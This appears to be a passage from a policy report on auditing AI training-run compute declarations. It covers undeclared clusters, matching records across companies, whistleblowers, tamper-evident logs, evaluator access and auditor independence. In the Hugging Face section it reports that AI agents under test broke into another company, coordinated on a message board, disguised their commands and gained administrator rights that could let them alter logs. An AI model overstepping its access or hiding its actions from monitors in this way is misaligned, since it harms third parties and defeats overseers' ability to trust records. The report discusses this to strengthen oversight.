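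Several later designs put the recording equipment outside the chips for this reason. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering and leaving a data centre. On request, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on agreements between rival states, focuses on equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. In another version of the same work, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the operator would commit to its evidence and store it. The verifier would then choose a random part to examine in a secure environment that released only an agreed result.

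*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes instead to limit what can leave the data centre. The verifier would repeatedly pick an output at random and ask the operator to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would have produced something very close to it. The closer the match, the less room the outputs have for the results of undeclared work. The invented model fills about 1,000 gigabytes, so to stop a model of that size from leaving within a year, unexplained traffic would have to stay below about 32 kilobytes a second.

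All these methods assume the verifier knows where the cluster is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves preventing undeclared computing resources out of scope.

### Clusters that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues' distinction between undeclared uses of declared clusters and clusters that are themselves undeclared largely determines what a private auditor can do.

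| Where the undeclared run took place | What the client's auditor can do | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster the client declared | Account for all its chip-hours | Independent meters, if the client might tamper with its own |
| Chips the client rented | Compare its contracts and payments with the provider's records | A power to make every provider answer |
| A cluster the client owns but did not declare | Look for payments for chips, buildings and electricity | A chip registry and a right to inspect |
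| A cluster belonging to another company or a government | Almost nothing | A chip registry, satellite images and intelligence |

Financial records are the auditor's best chance of finding a cluster the client has hidden. At about $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost $600 million, and a company that bought them in secret would probably have to falsify its accounts as well as its declaration. But if a government or a friendly company paid for the chips, the client's accounts could be correct. Baker and colleagues therefore treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods.

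States can search for undeclared training runs without the developer's consent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this unilateral verification and gives satellite imagery and intelligence operations as examples. It describes unilateral verification as useful for seeing the broad outline of another country's activities, such as its investment in computing and power supply, but of limited use for finding out what its computers are calculating. The outline may be enough to find undeclared clusters. If the agreement requires states to declare every large cluster, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it is calculating.

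*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Chips are easier to track because few companies make them, while a search could miss a large run that several ordinary data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might be able to carry out together. A registry would record each chip when it left the factory and every later change of owner or location. An auditor could then compare the client's list of chips with the registry's list for that client, which would be a much better way to check that the client's list is complete than taking the client's word for it.

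Experience with US export controls suggests that such a registry would take a lot of work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that the responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has records of how many chips exporters shipped but generally not of the chips now at each site. Many chips pass through a large, scattered network of resellers, and tracing them all through paperwork would not be feasible. The agency could still have auditors check the serial numbers of a random sample on site. It could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers signals from trusted servers.

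Avellar and Grunewald think that private auditors could do much of this work if the agency set up a system to accredit them. But a site visit is not conclusive. They cite a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, partly by deceiving inspectors. They advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the people who meet them and to test that the equipment works.

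Thorough checks on declared clusters cannot make up for a failure to find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. A violator could also split the work between declared and undeclared clusters and stay below the threshold for each. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting each threshold at half the overall limit, or 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

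### Comparing records across companies

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible, now or in the near future, to verify the amount, location and allocation of computing. For rented chips, Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's code or data. But a customer that rented from three providers might not trigger a warning at any of them, so somebody would have to add up each customer's chip-hours across providers.

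Auditors could look for undeclared training runs if they were allowed to compare records. Suppose that a cloud provider reports renting 60,000 chips to two developers. The auditor of one developer finds a contract for 20,000, and the auditor of the other finds one for 30,000. Neither auditor alone would notice anything wrong, but comparing all three sets of records would show that 10,000 chips are missing from somebody's declaration. Auditors could compare a chip manufacturer's deliveries with its customers' lists in the same way.

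Company auditors already write to banks and suppliers to confirm balances, usually with the client's permission. They don't normally exchange files with the auditors of the client's competitors, and their duty of confidentiality would prevent it. A treaty could solve this by having every auditor send the permitting authority a short table listing chips, chip-hours and the other party to each contract. The authority could match the tables without seeing any code, data or prices.

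Avellar and Grunewald come closest to this with their proposal to audit the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer. They call the idea novel, rate its effectiveness as medium and consider it relatively invasive. Comparing records would be less useful if the provider was helping to hide the run. If the two companies agreed on the same false figures, their records would match, and the auditor would need a third set, such as the manufacturer's, to contradict them.

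### Staff as a source of evidence

Large training runs need many people, and any of them could tell an auditor about a run missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. The lists leave out many others who might know something, including suppliers, finance staff and the people who build and maintain data centres. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and it is one of the few methods that could reveal both undeclared clusters and undeclared uses of declared ones.

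An employee may know about a run without knowing that the developer failed to declare it. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees look at the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, under supervision and without being able to copy them. An engineer who had worked on a large run would notice if the declaration left it out. The developer would regularly send all the relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that the developer could not tell who had reported something.

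Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. A halt could not rely on fines to fund rewards, because a government that had supported an undeclared run would be unlikely to fine the developer. The parties to the agreement would need a common fund, and Baker and colleagues suggest that they might also have to offer whistleblowers asylum.

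Large rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that somebody could confirm independently. An auditor should be just as cautious about using a report as evidence. A report that 5,000 chips in a certain building ran an undeclared project throughout March would not justify an adverse opinion by itself. But the auditor would then know which month, machines and payments to examine, and a focused search could find a run that random sampling had missed.

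The absence of reports is much weaker evidence. A developer could tell only a small, loyal group about the run, and staff may have good reason to fear a government that wants it kept secret. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowing to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would need to know about each run.

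## Access to logs, machines and staff

Most of the evidence for a declaration is inside the developer's offices and data centres, so an auditor can check only what the developer lets it see. Outside assessors gained much wider access to AI companies during 2026, but mainly to study how models behave rather than how much computing their training used.

### Which records support which claim

Developers already keep most of the records an auditor would need, because their own engineers use them. These include logs from the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to each piece of work. They also include telemetry, which is a stream of measurements of the chips' operation, and the experiment tracker, which is a shared record of each run's settings and results.

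| Record | What it contains | Claim it mainly supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | Which job used which chips, and when | Occurrence, completeness | Work started outside the scheduler |
| Chip telemetry | Each chip's load, power and temperature | Accuracy of the chip-hours, completeness | What the chips were calculating |
| Checkpoints | Saved states of the model | Occurrence | Training after the last checkpoint |
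| Experiment tracker | Settings, step counts and error curves | Accuracy | Runs that nobody registered |
| Data manifest | A list of the data files, with sizes and hashes | Accuracy of the token count | Whether the run used those files |
| Purchasing records | Payments for chips, cloud services, buildings and power | Completeness | Chips that somebody else paid for |
| Staff interviews | What people worked on, and explanations of the other records | All three | Anything the staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

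These records are more useful together. For the invented run, the scheduler log should contain 43.2 million chip-hours, and the telemetry should show the same chips busy at the same times. The tracker should show 1.25 million steps, and the manifest should list 20 trillion tokens. A developer that had used 30 trillion tokens would have to alter both the tracker and the manifest, and still explain the extra chip time.

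The experiment tracker can also help auditors find undeclared runs. Developers usually test settings on small models before they start a large run, so the developer should explain any series of trials that isn't followed by a declared run.

Auditors would still need people to explain the records to them. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask is no better off than one with no documents. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. To audit a declaration, the team would need at least someone who has operated a large cluster, someone who has written training code and an accountant for the purchasing records.

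### What the Hugging Face investigation revealed about logs

The developer produces almost all of these records, which is their basic weakness. An administrator can delete a job from the scheduler log, and even an honest employee can leave jobs out when preparing a list for the auditor. For example, if the scheduler treated each of the 103 restarts of Reflection AI's Beam run as a new job, a list of successfully completed jobs would contain only the last one. Company auditors face the same problem, and ISA 500 requires them to consider whether information from the client is accurate and complete before they rely on it.

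Outside investigators faced this problem in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

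The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI provided a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated the attack.

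To test whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor of a training run could similarly pick random chips and times from the servers' electricity meters and look for the matching job in the scheduler log. If all 100 picks had a matching job, the auditor could be 95% confident that the log left out less than 3% of the chip-hours. For the invented run, 3% is 1.3 million chip-hours, enough for almost two runs at the limit set by Scher and colleagues, so the auditor would need a much larger sample. METR also had to compare two sets of OpenAI's own records, which is better for finding careless gaps than deliberate ones.

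AI agents, as well as the developer, might falsify the logs. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. The investigators found only small tests of this, but they could not rule out subtler cases. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages from the message board, agents had also gained administrator rights on a cluster running the board's software. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but could not rule it out.

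If the AI agents working on a training run can alter its logs, an honest developer could give an auditor false records without knowing it. In an October post listed in its *Updates*, METR recommends protecting monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. For a training run, this would mean storing the logs where those agents cannot reach them.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although some of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. They found its judgement poor and could not rule out that it had misled them. Auditors could add up the entries in a scheduler log with ordinary software, but they would have the same difficulty with several years of staff messages.

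### Making logs harder to falsify

The simplest remedy is for auditors to extract the data themselves. The developer would give them a read-only account on the scheduler's database, and they would write their own queries. They should copy the whole job table, not only the entries that look suspicious, because a developer that can see their queries would otherwise learn what they suspect. If security rules forbid such an account, an auditor could sit beside an administrator, dictate the query and watch it run.

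Direct extraction does not help if someone changed the database the week before. The developer would also need an append-only log, where its software can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Each entry would have a number, a digital signature and, as in the log of training steps, the hash of the previous entry. The software would send the latest hash to the auditor every hour, so the auditor could detect any later change to an earlier entry.

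A signed entry can still be false, and a machine that is not connected to the log produces no entries at all. Every registered chip could therefore report once a minute, even when idle, so that the auditor could ask about every gap. This would not reveal chips that nobody had registered. For 20,000 chips over 90 days, the log would receive 2.6 billion reports. At 200 bytes each, they would fill about half a terabyte, much less than one checkpoint of the invented model.

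The remaining safeguard is to compare the log with outside records such as cloud invoices. The auditor should get these directly from the company that issued them, since a developer that has falsified its log could also falsify its copy of an invoice.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Training code, data mixtures and model designs are valuable to competitors, and someone who stole a finished model could use it without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

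If auditors read the material at the developer's site, it is less likely to leak from their own systems. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a firm that kept the training records of several frontier developers would be a much more attractive target. The auditor's working papers could stay in a locked room at the developer's site, with hashes held elsewhere so that the developer could not change the papers without detection.

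Splitting the audit team limits how much any one person learns. One group could examine the training data and another the chips, so that neither could reconstruct the whole method. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, a small group that sees both sides' confidential figures and passes on only its conclusions. But the person who signs the audit opinion may then have to rely on evidence that only a colleague has seen. At least two people should therefore read each restricted record, and one of them should have no other work for the developer.

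A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result, could process some of the records without showing them to anyone. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested the idea in a small pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The purpose was to let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. In an audit, an enclave could add up the chip-hours in a secret job log. This would not show whether the log was accurate, and the enclave's security would depend on the processor's manufacturer.

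A security clearance can give an auditor access to restricted sites, but governments normally grant clearances only to their own citizens. This would exclude the foreign auditors whom other states might trust most. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States, so an auditor from abroad might need a licence to read certain chip or software documentation.

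Data localisation laws, which keep certain data inside a country, can prevent an audit firm from sending its working papers to headquarters. China refused for more than a decade to let the US audit regulator fully inspect Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. It agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress passed a law that could have removed the companies from American exchanges. A treaty could require governments to settle questions about auditors' access before any developer receives a permit, since a 90-day run could finish long before such a dispute was resolved.

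### The access that assessors have had

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessors worked from public information and publicly available products. Developers that allowed more access did so through individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public, and had considerable influence over the timing and scope of the work. Assessors also had little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and eight days for a biosecurity evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

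Some assessors reviewed documents as well as models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes its work on one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR had access to five passages that were missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had written or selected all of this material.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that Anthropic admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do so too. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which developers promised to work with external auditors or evaluators.

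Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, gives the details. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreements at length. The table compares three of the arrangements with the earlier Hugging Face investigation.

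| Arrangement | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts; interviews | OpenAI set the dates covered; seven agreed questions; no direct access to systems |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
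| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developer |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Checkpoints, training records and misbehaviour reports from one run | Only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |

The METR arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest, but it would not be enough to audit a declaration. Model architecture probably includes the number of parameters and how many the model uses for each token. Without those numbers, the auditor cannot calculate the compute from the size of the model and its data. Company laptops protect the developer's secrets, but a company can usually monitor what people do on its machines. An auditor looking for an undeclared run would need to read records without the developer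 seeing which ones.

METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run comes closer to auditing a declaration, because it covers one run and includes checkpoints and training records. But its purpose is to find misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests have missed, not to check how much computing the run used. OpenAI acknowledges the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

Critics consider the OpenAI agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi points out that the projects are short, that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans broader work with some of the assessors. All these arrangements are voluntary, which matters more for a halt than their exact terms, because a developer with something to hide could refuse to renew them.

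Very close access brings another risk. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise them. An authority could reduce this risk by rotating the auditors on site and having colleagues who have never worked there review their conclusions.

### Who controls publication

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to NDTV, the companies were concerned about trade secrets, and a person familiar with the talks said that the same information can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Anthropic then moved towards the evaluators' position. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Evaluators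 at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need its permission to publish.

The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers of company accounts never see the auditor's working papers either, but in many countries a regulator can inspect those papers, while METR's readers have no regulator to do this for them.

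Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI against a careless remark by an employee. But the rule would be unsuitable for a search for undeclared runs, because an engineer's account of such a run might be the only evidence at first. The auditor would have to be free to give that account to the permitting authority, whether or not the developer confirmed it.

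Even a formal right to publish doesn't remove all pressure. METR says it considered, while drafting and redacting its Hugging Face report, that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators again. It stands by its conclusions but says this concern affected some of its judgement calls. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model in the attack had been trained and used, which is the kind of information an auditor of a training run would need to report.

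A commentary in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the published version should record any serious disagreement. Under a halt, the permitting authority could do this. It would receive the full report, and the public would receive the opinion, the level of assurance and a list of anything the auditor could not check. An unqualified opinion reveals little about how a developer trains its models, so most disputes about what to withhold would concern the description of problems. Other states would still have to trust the authority's redactions unless they had the right to see the full report.

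### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can help an auditor only if they can speak without fear of losing their jobs. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

Both men linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside assessors. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote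 that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

Wang gave a different account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

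OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It told the US broadcaster NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written, including that OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside assessors. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge which account is right.

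Employees who don't know what they may share with auditors are likely to share less. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

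A permit for a training run could set such rules in advance. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss with the auditor and guarantee private interviews, which METR has also proposed. It could also require the developer to notify the permitting authority, with reasons, before dismissing an employee who had dealt with the auditor. The authority would not have to forbid the dismissal, since some employees do mishandle secrets, but it could arrange for the auditor to interview the employee before they lost their badge and email account.

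### When the developer refuses access

When a client withholds evidence, ISA 705, the IAASB's standard on modified opinions, requires company auditors to first ask management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditors normally inform the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If they cannot find one, they give a qualified opinion when the possible errors are material but confined to one part of the accounts. If the errors could be material and pervasive, the auditors must withdraw where this is practicable and lawful, or else disclaim an opinion.

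For a training run, the auditor could base this decision on how much computing the missing records might conceal. If the developer withheld the logs of 100 H100s for one day, the chips could have performed 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP at peak speed, which is below the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. A qualified opinion describing the gap would probably be enough. If the developer withheld the logs of 5,000 chips for ten days, the chips could have performed 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the threshold for a ban. The auditor should then disclaim an opinion, even if every other record agreed with the declaration. The auditor would also have to count small refusals together, because a developer could otherwise divide a large gap into many that look harmless.

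A disclaimer at the end of a 90-day run would come too late to stop it. The auditor should therefore report any refusal to the permitting authority within a day or two, and the authority could suspend the permit until the developer provided the records. The authority could also send its own inspectors, count all the unexplained chip-hours against the developer's permitted total, or refuse the next permit. The developer would have to keep its logs throughout, since it could otherwise delete them under an ordinary retention policy and claim it had nothing left to hand over.

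The reason for a refusal should affect the penalty but not the auditor's opinion. Under ISA 705, missing evidence limits an audit whether the client withheld it or lost it in a fire. The same would apply if a government forbade a developer to show its logs to a foreign auditor. The developer might deserve no punishment, but the other states would know no more about the run than if the developer itself had chosen to refuse. The authority would still have to suspend the permit, because a government could otherwise protect a forbidden run by declaring its records secret.

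## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access to a developer's records may still hesitate to report a violation if the developer can switch auditors. Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, and operators in the EU Emissions Trading System choose and pay their verifiers. If training run declarations followed the same pattern, the developer would be the auditor's customer, and the states relying on the audit opinion would have no contract with the auditor.

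### How clients influence auditors

A developer can influence its auditor most directly by threatening to hire another firm. An audit firm with five developers as its only clients, each paying $4 million a year, would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The developer wouldn't need to make the threat openly, because the firm would know that a reputation for leniency attracts clients.

A large accounting firm could easily afford to lose one audit, but it would have more to lose if it also sold the developer other services, such as tax advice or consulting. Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, as Brundage and colleagues note. An accounting firm can also sell the developer's products. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to its own clients.

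Familiarity can weaken an audit even when no money is at stake. Auditors who return to the same client every year may start to see things as its managers do and keep looking for the problems they found last time.

AI developers can pay far more than audit firms, so an auditing engineer who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to avoid a quarrel with it now. Paying the audit firm from a public fund would not remove this incentive, because it affects the individual auditor rather than the firm.

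### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more honest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from a certified firm, which they hired and paid themselves. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly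 $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into 240 that stayed under the old rules and 233 that came under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
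- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited the plants in the study, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

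Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

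Auditors under the old rules evidently invented figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because the plants' waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these plants, so their owners had the most to lose from an honest report. Similarly, if a permitting authority punished only very large overruns, accurate audits might do little to prevent small ones.

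Duflo and colleagues cannot tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. They added pay for accuracy a year later, and the pollution auditors reported then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. The researchers expected the other changes to work only in combination. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and continue to invent readings, or share the money with the plant.

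The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude. The new rules did not persuade more plants to file a report. Each year, about 30% of the plants under those rules filed none, some because they claimed to be exempt. Better incentives for auditors therefore do little about training runs that are never declared, which would be the more dangerous kind of cheating under a halt.

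### Evidence from ratings and supply chains

Payment has a similar effect on credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose. In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients. An audit firm could apply this finding by having staff who never meet the developer make the final decision.

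*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand buying its goods, paid for the audit, and when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before. The study was not an experiment, so there may be other explanations. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, for example, and a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory has fixed them. But both results fit the pattern from Gujarat.

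The same study also found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, which is a reason for caution about rotation. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier summary of the research, reports that training in auditing helped, but that auditors with more formal education did not find significantly more violations. If a developer changes auditors every year, each new team has to learn how the developer's clusters work before it can notice anything odd. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books.

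### South Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea has tried assigning auditors on a much larger scale. Under a rule introduced in 2019, companies may choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. The company still pays the appointed auditor.

Researchers disagree about whether this has improved audits. Kim and Kim, in the journal *Accounting & Finance*, link it to less earnings smoothing, the practice of shifting profit between years to make results look steadier. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, which compares companies with assigned and freely chosen auditors before and after the change, also finds an improvement. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the first three years, finds that audit quality fell on average and rose only at companies that had kept their previous auditor for at least six years. All three studies infer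 quality from patterns in published accounts, since nobody repeated the auditors' work as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Korean companies argue that replacing the auditor would be enough, whoever chooses the new one. The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that managers' discretionary adjustments to profit fell in the year before the regulator's appointee arrived. A likely reason is that companies and their auditors knew a new auditor would soon examine their work. For training runs, this would support giving auditors fixed terms and having each new auditor review part of its predecessor's last file.

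Assignment can also be expensive. *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* (The Asia Business Daily) reports that the average audit fee of a listed Korean company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million a few years later. Korea had also introduced standard audit hours, so assignment explains only part of the increase. But a company that cannot refuse its auditor has little power to negotiate the fee. The fixed fee in Gujarat prevented this. *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee* (2025) also found that Korean fees fall again when the assigned term ends, though by less at companies with an audit committee, the part of a board that oversees the auditor.

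### How AI assessors are funded

The organisations most likely to audit training runs have tried to limit their financial ties to developers, but they still need developers' help. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But developers give it "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without charge.

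Apollo Research argues instead, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. An unpaid assessor has no fee to lose, but it can only do as much work as its donors will fund. This may be acceptable for voluntary research, but it would be a poor basis for a legal requirement, because a developer's permit could then depend on whether a charity had raised enough money that year.

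Donors can have interests of their own. AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes AI auditing but does not intend to conduct any itself, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Its funders included an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Another funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers use, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. If a few foundations paid for most of the field, assessors would have to worry about displeasing those foundations instead.

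Assessors who refuse developers' money still depend on them for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need good relations with a developer to see its next model, which puts pressure on them to soften their findings. METR acknowledged a similar concern when it wrote its Hugging Face report. Under a halt, a permit could require the developer to provide records, workspace and chip time to whichever auditor the authority named, so the auditor would not have to treat them as favours.

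### Options for training run declarations

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the client, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but they recommend none because there is so little evidence. To compare the options, suppose six developers want permits and only four firms are qualified to audit them.

| Option | Effect of having six developers and four firms | Effect on dependence |
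|---|---|---|
| The authority assigns the auditor | Conflicts of interest may leave only one eligible firm | The developer cannot dismiss the auditor |
| A levy pays the auditor | Income can be steady even when there are few runs | Replaces fees, donations and free computing |
| An insurer pays the auditor | There are too few policies to estimate the risk well | The auditor depends on the insurer instead |
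| Two auditors examine each run | Each firm has to cover three developers | The developer has to influence both |
| Each auditor serves one fixed term | Every firm can serve a developer once in 12 years, with three-year terms | The auditor has no renewal to hope for |

**Assignment by the authority** would remove the most direct pressure, but a random draw would add little in a market of four firms. If one firm had sold the developer security testing, another had recently hired one of the developer's managers and a third had just finished its term as auditor, only one would be left to draw. The developer could also cultivate good relations with all four in advance. It matters more that the developer could not dismiss its assigned auditor.

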